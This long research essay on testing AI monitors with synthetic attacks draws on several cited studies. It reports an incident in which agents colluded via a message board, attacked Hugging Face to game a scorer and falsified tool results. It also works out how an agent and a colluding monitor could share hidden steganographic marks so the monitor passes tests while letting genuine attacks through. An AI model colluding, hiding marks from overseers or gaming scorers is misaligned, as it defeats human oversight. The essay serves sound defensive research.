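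| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 14% |

By the earlier formula, the distance for Sonnet 4.6 is at least 0.58 with the high-stakes scenarios and at least 0.21 with the ordinary tasks. The task can't explain all of this difference, because the high-stakes transcripts also had more than one user message and were compared with ordinary chats, which a judge can easily tell from a coding session.

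### Why the two studies disagree

An accuracy of 62% corresponds to a win rate of 38%, about twice the rate Ahlqvist and colleagues achieved against the matching originals. Several differences between the studies could explain the gap.

The judges in the later study were newer and probably better at the task. Ahlqvist and colleagues also tested Claude Haiku 4.5 as a judge, a small model from the same period as the UK AISI judges. In the comparison with all 50 originals, unmodified Petri won 47% of the time with Haiku, against 14% with Opus 4.8.

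How researchers pair transcripts probably matters too, since win rates were lower against the matching original than against all 50 originals. Souly and colleagues say they drew the two transcripts in each pair from different datasets. If their pairs mixed tasks, their results should be compared with the higher figures, which makes the gap between the studies smaller.

Simulators given a summary of the whole session had information about how the work developed, while those given only the opening request had to infer it. The choice of simulating model also affected the results. With Opus 4.7 as the judge, unmodified Petri's win rate ranged from 9% to 22% across simulating models and wordings of the request.

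The real sessions may also have been unusual. The staff of an institute that tests AI models use Claude Code partly to build tests. In one real session, a researcher wanted help altering transcripts so that models under evaluation would report being in deployment, and Sonnet 4.5 at first refused. A judge could easily mistake such a session for a test, which would help explain the scores below 50%. Some pairs also differed in which model did the work, because Sonnet 4.5 did it in all the real sessions and each judge's own model did it in the simulated ones.

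Win rates are also an imperfect measure. In one set of experiments with Opus 4.7, re-creations made with real coding-agent software beat those from unmodified Petri in 59% of direct comparisons, but won slightly less often against the real sessions (13.6%, compared with 15.8% for unmodified Petri). The judge can't have been ranking all transcripts on one consistent scale of realism, so a difference of a few points between studies means little.

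The age of the judges and the pairing have the most direct support, because Ahlqvist and colleagues saw both effects in one study. So the UK AISI result mainly describes models from late 2025, and a developer shouldn't count on it for a current monitor.

Testers who edit attacks into real work avoid most of this problem, but they still have to choose the misdeed. Neither study compared staged misdeeds with genuine ones.

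### Nobody has a sample of genuine attacks

For a monitor, the distance that matters is between synthetic attacks and genuine attacks by a scheming agent, which pursues harmful aims and hides them. Nobody has a representative sample of genuine attacks, so a developer could not fill in the "genuine" column of the invented table from data or be sure that its four rows cover every case.

Tests of agents haven't supplied a sample either. Souly and colleagues ran their sabotage scenarios on four models. A grading model flagged some transcripts as sabotage, but human reviewers read a subset of these and judged every one a false alarm. The researchers add that a model might sabotage research only when it is highly confident it won't be caught, or after a trigger they didn't test.

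The distribution could also change in response to the tests. An agent that knows which misdeeds testers usually stage can choose others. It should prefer attacks that look innocent if it expects an honest monitor, and attacks that nobody would stage if it expects a colluding one. A list of attack types that was once complete may therefore have gaps now.

A monitor that runs on the agent's own model may have an advantage over the testers. It can consider what it would do with the same files and permissions, and treat an attack it wouldn't have chosen as probably staged. The testers have to guess what the model would choose. They could ask the same model to suggest attacks, but a model with hidden aims could withhold the ones it would use.

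The size of this advantage is unknown. The monitor works under different instructions from the agent, and an agent's choices are partly random. A monitor that let through only the attack it considered most likely would miss many genuine ones. But the testers can't measure how well the monitor predicts the agent, for the same reason they can't measure the distance.

### Could the Hugging Face incident serve as a sample?

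In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation did serious harm that nobody had asked for. They were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 of them communicated through an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning.

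These are records of real misconduct, which testers otherwise lack. They could run a monitor on these records or compare their synthetic attacks with them. But the incident differs from deliberate, concealed sabotage in several ways.

The agents were mostly trying to cheat on a test. Many had tasks impossible to complete as intended, and they wanted to trick the automated scorer into passing them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that scorer worked. Greenblatt (2026), who took part in the investigation for Redwood Research, writes in a summary of the same title that the agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". They tried to falsify the record of their actions but showed no interest in hiding their reasoning, which often made their intentions explicit. A scheming agent would presumably hide its intentions from a monitor that reads its reasoning.

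The setting was also unlike ordinary work. The agents knew that a scorer would grade them, so a monitor would be right to conclude that the transcripts came from an evaluation. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, and their transcripts were often millions of tokens long. Even a very realistic synthetic attack in a customer's coding session would be easy to tell apart from any of them.

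The 700 attackers are not 700 independent examples, either. Of the agents that had been active on the board for some hours before the attack began, over 90% quickly joined it. METR sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that traced back to a single coordinating agent. The incident is therefore closer to one observation than to hundreds for estimating how often agents choose one kind of misdeed over another. It also suggests that genuine attacks can come in bursts, which evenly spaced tests would not imitate.

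The way the transcripts were selected also biases the sample. OpenAI found them mainly by searching for traces of the message board, and otherwise for signs of the intrusion, so the sample leaves out attacks that nobody noticed. The records aren't entirely reliable either, because agents had falsified tool results in about 7% of the transcripts. All the cases METR found were small, obvious experiments, but it couldn't rule out subtler ones.

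The incident is more useful for finding missing types of attack. One genuine case shows that agents attempt a certain kind of misdeed, though estimating how often they do so takes a representative sample. Testers who had staged only single-agent misconduct would learn from the incident that they also need cases where agents work together or falsify their own records.

There is also weak evidence that copies of a model can predict one another. METR often saw agents understand messages that seemed to contain too little context to make sense. METR suggests that the agents may have shared that context implicitly, because they were the same or similar models working on similar tasks. These observations don't measure prediction, and the agents had good reason to cooperate. But a monitor that guesses what its own model would do as an agent would rely on the same kind of shared background.

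METR's own method was close to a test of monitoring. The investigators had too much text to read, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents involved, analyse it. The model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. A second instance, asked to review the case, replied that the first account might have overstated the concern, because the other agents on the board had approved the action. METR saw no outright lies, but couldn't rule out that the model had misled the investigators on purpose. Nobody can calculate a catch rate from this unless humans read all the transcripts.

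How often agents behave this way is still unknown. METR didn't investigate whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, though it mentions in its report that agents from other companies have also set up improvised message boards. The news site The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to have enough access to search training data for similar incidents and count them. Such a count would give testers their first real frequencies, but only for training environments, where agents may attempt different things than they would when working for customers.

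## Could a genuine attack carry a mark that no test can copy?

Stylistic traces and unusual choices of task accidentally reveal that an attack is synthetic. An agent might also mark its attacks on purpose so that the monitor can recognise them. If every genuine attack carried a mark that the agent and the monitor knew but the testers didn't, the testers couldn't copy it, and any attack without it would be a test. A colluding monitor could then report every attack without the mark and let the others through.

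This possibility is hypothetical, but it matters because testers might fail to find such a mark however carefully they looked.

### How long a mark would have to be

Some synthetic attacks will carry a short mark by chance. If the mark is one bit, a feature with two equally likely values, half of the synthetic attacks will match it. With *k* independent bits, 1 in 2^*k* will match.

These chance matches limit what a colluding monitor can do. If it ignored every attack with the right value of a one-bit mark, it would report only half of the synthetic attacks and fail the test. The table shows how far its catch rate on genuine attacks could drop if it notices every attack and has to score at least 95% on the test.

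| Length of the mark | Synthetic attacks that match by chance | Lowest possible catch rate on genuine attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 50% | 90% |
| 2 bits | 25% | 80% |
| 3 bits | 12.5% | 60% |
| 4 bits | 6.25% | 20% |
| 5 bits | 3.1% | 0% |

With one bit, for example, the monitor can ignore a tenth of the attacks that match, which lowers its test score by 5 points and lets through a tenth of the genuine attacks. With five bits, it can ignore every attack that matches and still score almost 97%.

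### What it means for a mark to be secure

Steganography hides the existence of a message, while encryption hides only its content. In the standard illustration, which Simmons introduced in 1983, two prisoners plan an escape by letter while a warden reads their mail. The warden will punish them for anything that looks like a code, so the letters have to look ordinary.

Researchers who apply this picture to AI usually treat the monitor as the warden, but here the monitor is the second prisoner and the testers are the warden.

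Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, treats the warden's task as a statistical test between two distributions. Let *C* be the distribution of ordinary texts and *S* the distribution of texts that contain something hidden, as they appear to somebody without the key. The relative entropy between them is

*D*(*C*‖*S*) = Σ *C*(*x*) log(*C*(*x*)/*S*(*x*)),

where the sum runs over all possible texts *x*. It measures how much evidence an ordinary text provides, on average, that it is ordinary. If *D* is 0, the distributions are identical and no warden can do better than guess, even with unlimited computing power. If *D* is small, the warden can do only slightly better.

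Relative entropy also limits the total variation distance. Pinsker's inequality states that TV is at most √(*D*/2), with *D* in nats. Suppose the only difference is a feature that appears in 50% of ordinary texts and 60% of marked ones. Then *D* is about 0.020 nats, so TV is at most 0.101, compared with a true value of 0.1.

Hopper, Langford and von Ahn (2002), in *Provably Secure Steganography*, replaced the all-powerful warden with one that has limited computing power. The 2009 journal version describes security as a game in which the warden receives either ordinary messages or messages with hidden content and has to say which. The warden knows the hiding method, the distribution of ordinary messages and everything sent so far, and it chooses what the sender hides, but it doesn't know the secret key.

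The warden's advantage is the difference between how often it answers "hidden content" in the two cases. A method is secure if no warden with realistic computing power has more than a negligible advantage. This advantage is again the computational version of TV, averaged over the keys the sender might be using.

One way the definition suits agent transcripts is that it lets the probability of each message depend on all earlier messages, much as each step in a transcript depends on the steps before it. Hopper and colleagues criticise Cachin's own construction for assuming that ordinary messages are equally likely in any order.

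Hopper and colleagues proved that secure methods of hiding messages exist if and only if one-way functions do, provided that the sender can sample ordinary messages. A one-way function is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Much of modern cryptography assumes that such functions exist, so testers can't dismiss secure marks as mathematically impossible without rejecting that assumption.

### Why inspection would fail

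If a mark is secure in this sense, testers without the key can't find it by reading attacks or by training a classifier on them, because marked attacks look to them like the unmarked attacks the same agent would have written. But for the particular key that the agent and monitor share, marked and unmarked attacks may hardly overlap.

The detectors described earlier might reach an AUROC of only 0.5 even if the monitor recognised every synthetic attack. The bound on catch rates would still hold, but the testers would underestimate TV because they couldn't check for the mark.

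Testers also couldn't reproduce the mark deliberately, because they wouldn't know what to reproduce. But the definition covers only detection, so they might copy the mark unknowingly if they copied a genuine attack word for word. They would need genuine attacks to do this, and with enough of them they could measure the catch rate directly.

In *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) suggest looking at behaviour instead of text, because hidden information is useful only if it changes what somebody does. They compare how much a text helps a model that may know how to decode the hidden information with how much it helps a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't. They call the difference the steganographic gap.

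They tested this on a simple coin-tracking task with models they had trained to reason in a private code. The gap, which can be at most 1, was 0.92 when the trusted model had no such training and about 0 when both models were the same.

The method could in principle expose a mark that is undetectable in the text. But to apply it to a monitor, testers would have to ask both models to tell genuine attacks from synthetic ones. Testers would need genuine attacks for this, and a colluding monitor could do badly on purpose.

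### Would two instances of a model meet the assumptions?

The theorems assume that the two parties share a key the warden doesn't have. Two instances of the same model share weights, which might contain something usable as a key. But the developer also has the weights and can run the model on any input, so nothing in them is secret in the theorems' sense.

In practice, the developer may be unable to recognise the key, just as researchers couldn't reliably predict the section sign from a model's activations. The theorems don't cover a warden who holds the key without recognising it. A monitor from another developer would share no weights with the agent and would be less likely to share a key with it. This isn't a complete safeguard, because cryptographers have since shown that, under additional assumptions, two parties don't need to agree on a key in advance.

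The sender must also have enough freedom in choosing the text. Hopper and colleagues measure this freedom by minimum entropy, which is −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability of the most likely text. If the most likely version of a command has a probability of 0.9, the minimum entropy is only 0.15 bits. They show that, for a broad class of methods, a warden can detect hidden content that exceeds the minimum entropy.

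By the same reasoning, a five-bit mark is secure only if the likeliest version of the whole attack has a probability of at most 1 in 32. About 33 independent commands like the one above would be needed to provide that much freedom, but a few sentences of ordinary prose could easily provide it. This assumption is therefore an obstacle only for very short attacks.

The sender must also be able to produce ordinary messages, because a mark that changes their distribution can be detected. A language model seems well suited to this, since it writes by sampling from its own distribution. But Hopper and colleagues warn that their proofs hold only if the sampling is perfect, and they call this requirement the weakest point of their constructions.

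Cachin's *D* is well defined for an agent's transcripts, but neither testers nor anyone else can calculate it. According to Anwar and colleagues, classical detection compares a suspicious text with a known distribution of innocent ones, and no such distribution is available for a model's reasoning. To collect innocent examples, researchers would first have to know which examples contain hidden content. Normal reasoning also varies between models, so examples from one model may be a poor guide to another.

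Even if the assumptions hold, the model must also be able to carry out the calculation. The UK AI Security Institute's research agenda *Information Theory and Cryptography* notes that cryptographically strong methods usually require much deeper circuits than a language model has available in a single pass. According to the agenda, it is unclear whether a network could learn such circuits and whether training would encourage it to. A weaker mark might still get past human reviewers, but without a theorem protecting it, a good enough detector could find it.

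*Early Signs of Steganographic Capabilities in Frontier LLMs* judged that models' ability to hide information was at an early stage and probably not enough to evade well-designed monitors. The more recent *Despite Instructions* (2026) found greater abilities. Rewriting the text weakened them but did not reliably eliminate them.

### Rewriting every transcript

Testers may not need to find a mark if they can destroy it. The main proposal is to have a separate model reword every transcript, without changing its meaning, before the monitor reads it. Paraphrasing was an early suggestion for a related problem. *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning* (2023) warned that models able to hide information could communicate secretly with other instances, and Anwar and colleagues credit it with proposing paraphrasing as a defence.

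The theoretical support comes from a result called the data-processing inequality. Let *P*′ and *Q*′ be the distributions of genuine and synthetic attacks after rewriting. If the same rewriter processes both kinds without knowing which is which, then

TV(*P*′, *Q*′) ≤ TV(*P*, *Q*).

A monitor with the original transcript could run the rewriter itself and judge the result, so rewriting cannot let it distinguish anything it couldn't have distinguished before. This holds even if the rewriter is random or badly designed. It also applies to unintended traces of style, which rewriting may blur too.

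The one-bit mark shows how large the improvement can be. Suppose the bit is always 1 in genuine attacks and is 1 in half of the synthetic ones, and that the attacks are otherwise alike. TV is then 0.5. Now suppose that the rewriter replaces the bit with a coin flip 80% of the time and leaves it alone otherwise. The chance that the bit is 1 after rewriting is

- 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6 for a genuine attack, and
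- 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.5 for a synthetic one.

TV has fallen to 0.1, so a score of 95% now guarantees a catch rate of at least 85% on genuine attacks, up from 45%.

*Strong data processing inequalities and Φ-Sobolev inequalities for discrete channels* (2014) gives the general rule. Processing multiplies TV by at most the Dobrushin coefficient, which is the largest TV between the output distributions of any two inputs. In the example, the rewriter outputs 1 with probability 0.6 when the input is 1 and 0.4 when the input is 0. The coefficient is therefore 0.2, so the original TV of 0.5 falls to 0.1. A second pass through the same rewriter would reduce it to 0.02. *Strong data-processing inequalities for channels and Bayesian networks* (2015) extends such estimates to networks of processing steps.

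Longer marks are harder to erase because the faint traces left in each bit add up. If the mark had 100 bits and the rewriter treated each one independently in the same way, TV would still be about 0.69 afterwards.

If rewriting destroys the mark and nothing else distinguishes genuine attacks from synthetic ones, a colluding monitor must either report the genuine attacks too or fail the test.

### How much can a faithful rewriter remove?

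A rewriter that replaced every transcript with the same sentence would reduce TV to 0, but the monitor could no longer tell harmful work from harmless work. A useful rewriter has to preserve that difference.

This requirement severely limits what the Dobrushin coefficient can guarantee. Suppose a monitor reading rewritten transcripts reports 95% of attacks and 1% of harmless transcripts. The TV between rewritten attacks and rewritten harmless transcripts must then be at least 0.94, and the coefficient must be at least as large. Even with a coefficient of 0.94, the rule guarantees only that a TV of 0.5 between genuine and synthetic attacks will fall to 0.47 or less.

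The real reduction may be much greater, because a paraphraser can change the wording thoroughly while leaving the harm visible. To prove that it is greater, testers would need a bound that applies only to transcripts with the same content. AISI lists theoretical bounds on paraphrasing among its open problems.

Hopper and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about wardens who alter messages. A warden can destroy all hidden information by replacing every message with a fresh, unrelated one, but may fail if each replacement must stay close to the original. They prove that hidden content can survive any warden limited in this way, as long as the parties know the warden's limits and no single replacement would be acceptable for practically every original. They describe their own method as most likely impractical, so the result shows only that no general theorem can guarantee that faithful rewriting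 removes hidden content.

Anwar and colleagues got a better result in their coin-tracking task by training a small model as the rewriter. They rewarded it for closing the steganographic gap and penalised it for changing the original model's answers. It nearly eliminated the gap, largely by making the hidden content usable to the trusted model, which a rewriter without this reward did not do. A rewriter like this would help testers read a mark, and they could then copy it. But the researchers could measure the gap because they had trained the code into the model themselves. Testers facing an unknown mark would have nothing comparable to train a rewriter on.

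### What rewriting can break

Testers have to rewrite everything the monitor reads, in real use as well as in tests, for as long as the monitor runs. If they rewrote only the synthetic attacks, the rewriter's style would identify the tests, and TV could rise to nearly 1. The data-processing inequality would not prevent this, because it applies only when both kinds of attack go through the same process.

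Rewriting can also erase evidence. An agent might plant a security flaw by changing one comparison in a program. A rewriter that tidies the code may correct the flaw in the monitor's copy while it remains in the company's software. If testers tell the rewriter to leave code alone, any mark in the code survives. Prose can lose evidence too. Some rewrites in *Despite Instructions* changed facts, and one changed a statement that logs were available to say they were under active review.

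Anwar and colleagues describe both kinds of failure in a method that Anthropic has used to look for hidden reasoning. Researchers train one copy of a model on original reasoning and another on paraphrased reasoning, and treat a difference in performance as a sign of hidden content. But the test may miss hidden content that survives the paraphrase, or show a difference when nothing was hidden because the paraphrase removed legitimate steps.

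Testers can measure part of the loss by running the monitor on the same synthetic attacks with and without rewriting. If the catch rate falls from 95% to 80%, rewriting has made the attacks harder for the monitor to recognise. Testers can't use this comparison to tell whether rewriting destroys a mark, because the synthetic attacks never had one.

The rewriter may also be unreliable. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) points out that a weak model might miss important things, and a strong one, such as a copy of the model under suspicion, might itself be misaligned and collude. A colluding rewriter could preserve the mark or remove incriminating details. The developer would then need to trust the rewriter despite having much the same reasons to hesitate as it had with the monitor.

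### Marks in what the agent does

Even a perfect paraphraser changes only the wording. Hopper and colleagues note that the "documents" in their theory can be actions or timings as well as text, so a mark could lie in which of several suitable actions an agent takes. A faithful rewriter would leave that mark in place, because it has to report the actions correctly for the monitor to judge them.

If the monitor doesn't need exact times or message identifiers, testers can easily delete them from every transcript, but they can't delete the actions. The data-processing inequality guarantees that removing this information won't increase TV.

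An agent usually has less freedom in its actions than in its wording, because an attack succeeds only if certain steps happen in a workable order. This makes a mark harder to include, but not impossible. The five-bit mark in the table requires only that no single course of action has a probability above 1 in 32, and an agent session with hundreds of steps could easily allow that much variety.

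## How can synthetic attacks be made more lifelike?

Most methods for making tests realistic were developed for testing agents. In those tests, the agent supplies the behaviour and testers invent the surroundings, such as the user, the files and the tool results. When testers build a monitor test by editing an attack into real work, the surroundings already exist and they need to invent only the behaviour. Methods that improve the surroundings therefore help such a test less than their published results suggest, while methods that can improve any piece of text help more.

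A monitor also only reads, so testers can finish the whole transcript, check it for contradictions and correct it before the monitor sees any of it. An agent, however, may run a command that the testers didn't expect, and they then have to produce a believable result immediately.

### Real prompts, tools and code

In Petri, the simulating model normally makes up everything the tested model sees. Kissane and colleagues gave this simulator a library of real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases, indexed by the situations they suited. They tried it on five scenarios in which a coding assistant has to fix a bug, but one of the software's tests is impossible to pass and the user has asked it not to change the tests. The rise in win rate mentioned earlier, from 4.6% to 32.8%, is an average over 50 of these audits. Most audits still lost, but the win rate rose substantially even without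 the codebases.

The library mainly makes invented detail less of a giveaway. In one scenario, when the judge correctly identified the audit, its reasons included the audit being "too clean" much less often with the library than without it. Unrealistic users and artificial pressure also came up less often. Inconsistent tool results came up slightly more often, probably because a large real codebase is harder for a simulator to keep track of than a small invented one.

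Most of the work is in collecting the materials. They don't have to match the scenario closely. Less relevant codebases lowered the win rate only slightly, though the simulator was then more likely to make up code instead of using them.

Real examples helped less with user messages. In audits for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), Kissane and colleagues gave the simulator many real user messages as inspiration, but this had little effect. The companion post *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* describes generators whose single messages were harder to tell from real ones, but the full audits were as easy to recognise as before because the scenarios were harmful and the conversations developed unnaturally. Testers who start from a real transcript avoid this problem because they keep the real user's messages.

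The library also failed on a scenario in which the tested model could prevent its own shutdown, with the win rate staying near 0%. Rewriting the scenario to be more detailed and plausible raised the win rate to 15.0%, and adding the library then raised it only to 19.3%.

### What win rate should testers aim for?

A synthetic attack can pass for a genuine one without winning 50% of realism comparisons against ordinary work. Kissane and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 compare real transcripts, and it tended to judge real chats with harmful requests less realistic than the rest. The model apparently treats harmful requests as a sign of a test even when they are real. A genuine attack might therefore also lose most comparisons with ordinary work.

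Suppose genuine attacks would win 20% of these comparisons. Synthetic attacks that also won 20% would match them on this measure, and those that won 50% would look less suspicious than genuine attacks. Nobody can calculate the right figure without genuine attacks. Real chats in which users ask for harmful help could be a rough substitute, although a user's misuse differs from an agent's sabotage.

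### Running the agent in its real harness

Even with real materials, the simulator has to imitate the software around the agent. DISH (Deployment-Imitating SWE-Agent Harness), by Ahlqvist and colleagues, instead runs the tested model inside a real coding harness, such as Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI or Google's Gemini CLI. The harness supplies its own system prompt, tool definitions and automatic reminders. DISH intercepts the traffic between the harness and the model so that the simulator can still play the user and control tool results. Testers can also load a real code repository, according to Meridian Labs' documentation, *Dish*, so that the agent finds real content when it opens a file.

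This removes the cues that come from an imitated harness. On 12 coding scenarios and 12 rewordings of them, the win rate rose from 9% to 21% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 0.1% to 3% for GPT-5.5. The other gains were too small to rule out chance: from 1% to 2% for Claude Opus 4.7, from 2% to 3% for Claude Opus 4.8, and from 1% to 3% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. The tested models mentioned being in a test about as often as before.

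The gains may have been small because most of the scenarios were high-stakes, and a real harness doesn't make a high-stakes task more plausible. The researchers paired each model only with its own developer's harness, so they can't tell whether any real harness would help or only one that appeared in the model's training.

Testers who edit a transcript of real work don't need DISH, because the transcript already contains whatever the harness added. They would need DISH, or something like it, for attacks that don't fit into any transcript they have, for example because the agent would need permissions it rarely gets in ordinary sessions.

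### Starting from real records

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for estimating how an unreleased OpenAI model will behave in real use. The researchers cut off a recent ChatGPT conversation after one of the user's messages and have the new model write the next reply. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) presents the method as an addition to the company's other pre-release checks.

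The method addresses both kinds of cue because both the task and the surroundings are real. The tested models showed signs of suspecting a test about as often as in real use, and far less often than in traditional evaluations. Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change 84% of the time when the rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least a factor of 1.5 from one model to the next.

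The method's largest error for GPT-5.4 involved "calculator hacking", a form of cheating that first appeared in GPT-5.1. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the rate after release was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find the cause of such errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 continue conversations from its own deployment, which left differences between the simulated and real environments as the main possible source of error. These differences caused most of the largest errors, whereas using an older model's conversations would have put predictions off by a factor of about 2.5 at most. A simulation that starts from a real conversation can therefore still become unrealistic, especially when the model relies on tools.

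LURE (Ivanov and Africa, 2026) applies a similar idea to agents. According to Ahlqvist and colleagues, it replays a real agent session and adds a test prompt at the end, and the resulting tests approach the realism of genuine user conversations. To test a monitor, the addition would have to be an action by the agent, because a request from the user is not an attack.

Both methods need real records, which are private and may contain personal data. Outside testers can use public collections instead. Williams and colleagues found that conversations from WildChat gave weaker but still useful predictions.

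### The seam in an edited transcript

A synthetic attack made from a real transcript has a real setting, but the fabricated part doesn't fully match the rest. Part of the mismatch is stylistic, and testers can reduce it by imitating the agent's own writing.

The facts before and after an edit also have to match. Suppose testers add one harmful line to a program at step 40 of a 60-step session. If the agent displays the file at step 45, the new line has to appear. If an error message at step 50 refers to a line below it, that line's number has to go up by one. The list of changes at step 58 and the agent's final summary may need corrections too. Any contradiction would be a sign that the attack is synthetic, because a genuine attack leaves consistent traces unless the agent falsifies them.

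Testers could avoid these corrections by ending the transcript right after the harmful step. This works if the monitor reads an agent's work as it happens, because it wouldn't have access to later steps anyway. If the monitor normally reads finished sessions, an abrupt ending would reveal the test.

Testers could also make the harmful change in a copy of the real environment and let the agent continue from there. The tool results would then be correct without further editing. But testers would have to restore the environment as it was at that moment, and the calculator-hacking error shows that small differences can matter. The agent might also notice the harmful line and remove it, leaving no attack to catch.

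Synthetic and genuine attacks can also differ before the seam, though this is less visible. An agent that plans an attack might prepare for it, for instance by checking who reviews changes to a file. If testers leave the earlier steps untouched, their attacks will lack any preparation. A monitor could then treat a sudden attack in an otherwise innocent session as a sign of a test, if genuine attacks rarely look like that.

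Old transcripts can also reveal that an attack is synthetic. Developers often change system prompts and tools, so a transcript from three months ago may contain details that no current session has. Testers should therefore use recent transcripts and replace their synthetic attacks when the agent's software changes.

### Filtering out what looks artificial

The simplest way to improve fabricated text is to have another model reject whatever looks artificial. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) includes a realism filter that checks each of the simulator's actions before the tested model sees it, and sends back any it rates as implausible to be rewritten. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the filter is off by default and, when turned on, requires a realism score of at least 0.6 unless testers set a different threshold.

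The filter targets avoidable mistakes, such as a user who behaves implausibly, tool results that contradict each other, or an obviously planted temptation. On Claude models, it reduced evaluation awareness by a median of 37.2%. Rewriting the scenarios reduced it by 21.7%, and doing both reduced it by 47.3%. These are relative reductions, so a model that mentioned a test in 10% of audits would still do so in about 5% with both changes. The figures count only suspicions that the models voiced.

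Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents*, built a similar loop specifically for monitors. Their generator, STRIDE, works on whole transcripts:

1. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro writes a complete session from a short description of the setting, the user's task and, for an attack, the agent's misdeed.
2. Claude Sonnet 4 looks for evidence that the session is real and that it is fake, then rates its realism from 1 to 10.
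3. If the rating is below 7, Gemini rewrites the session using Claude's comments.

Most sessions passed after three or four rounds. The loop can find cues that a step-by-step filter would miss, such as a file whose contents change between steps. But Claude had to decide whether an agent had acted in a test environment or a model had invented the whole session. A transcript can pass this check and still look like a test, because a session in a test environment is also a test.

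### Do monitors chosen on synthetic attacks work on more realistic ones?

Storf and colleagues used STRIDE's transcripts to choose a monitor. They combined 15 sets of instructions with three models and kept the combination that best separated attacks from harmless sessions. They then tested it on sessions in which agents ran real code in isolated environments. To produce the attacks in these sessions, the researchers gave agents secret instructions to do harm, then removed those instructions from the transcripts.

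The researchers measured performance with a version of AUROC that counts only false-alarm rates up to 20%. Guessing scores 0.1 and a perfect monitor scores 1. The monitor chosen using STRIDE's transcripts scored 0.866, while another chosen and adjusted using 1,000 of the realistic sessions scored 0.81. The synthetic transcripts were therefore at least as useful for choosing a monitor in this setting, although the search with realistic sessions was limited.

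A developer can use synthetic attacks to choose the better of two monitors as long as the monitors rank in the same order on genuine attacks. Suppose one monitor catches 90% of synthetic attacks and 60% of genuine ones, and another catches 80% and 50%. A developer who tests them only on synthetic attacks would choose the right monitor but overestimate its catch rate on genuine attacks by 30 percentage points.

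The experiment also contains evidence that STRIDE's transcripts can be recognized as synthetic. When the researchers kept adjusting the monitors' instructions to improve results on synthetic data, performance on the realistic sessions generally stagnated or got worse. On inspection, the adjustments seemed to exploit quirks of the synthetic transcripts. The tuning made the monitors rely on features that distinguish synthetic attacks from realistic ones, even though these monitors had no reason to collude.

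### Refining each step by criticism and comparison

Critique refinement, another method by Ahlqvist and colleagues, keeps improving an action even if it already looks acceptable. It uses copies of the tested model as critics, because the aim is to remove the cues that this particular model notices. The loop works as follows:

1. The simulator drafts its next action, such as a user message or a tool result.
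2. A copy of the tested model reads the draft in context and explains what would make it look more like real use.
3. The simulator revises the draft.
4. Another copy compares the old and new versions and picks the one that looks more like real use.
5. The winner goes into the next round.

In the main version, four drafts go through two rounds each, and the four winners then compete in a knockout tournament. The table shows the results on 149 scenarios. The last two columns apply the earlier formula to a monitor that catches 95% of synthetic attacks, and show the most that such a score could guarantee if the real transcripts in the comparison had been genuine attacks.

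| Tested model | Win rate before | Win rate after | Guarantee at most, before | Guarantee at most, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | 40% | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | 15% | 32% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | 9% | 30% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | 48% | 63% |

The gains are large in relative terms, but Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 still recognised more than 90% of the audits. Combining critique refinement with DISH gave the highest win rates in the coding scenarios. For GPT-5.5, the win rate was 9% with both methods and 3% with DISH alone.

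To check the results without relying on a model's judgement, one of the researchers also rated how clearly the tested models voiced suspicion, in most cases without knowing which method had produced the transcript. The researcher rated only transcripts that at least one judge model had flagged, and counted the rest as showing no suspicion. The refined audit showed less suspicion in 31 of 52 matched pairs and more in four.

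Adding rounds of critique and revision helped more than adding drafts. With a single draft and 16 rounds, the win rate for Sonnet 4.6 rose from 9% to 34%, while choosing among several unrevised drafts barely improved it. A likely reason is that each critique identifies a flaw to correct, whereas an additional draft tends to repeat the simulator's usual patterns.

The main version is expensive. If each step takes one model call, an action requires 31 calls instead of one: seven for each of the four drafts and three for the tournament. Ahlqvist and colleagues compared it with spending a similar amount on longer audits, in which the simulator could go back and try again. For Sonnet 4.6, the most realistic attempt from a long audit had a win rate of 18%, compared with 28% for critique refinement. But the longer audits produced more misbehaviour, so they may be a better use of money when testers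 don't expect the model to exploit its recognition of a test.

Testing a monitor should take far fewer calls than running an audit, because testers only have to refine the steps they fabricate. Refining three edited steps in a real transcript takes 93 calls, compared with about 930 to refine every action in a 30-turn audit.

### Why realism can remove the attack

Methods that reward realism can weaken the attack, because the attack is often the least ordinary part of a transcript. In an early version of STRIDE, for example, the model that judged realism flagged the misdeed itself, and the next rewrite removed it. Storf and colleagues solved the problem by telling both models to ignore the misdeed in their judgements.

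That solution keeps the attack in the transcript, but as a result nobody checks whether the misdeed looks real. This matters little for a general training set, but in a real transcript with one edited step, the misdeed is the only part that needs checking.

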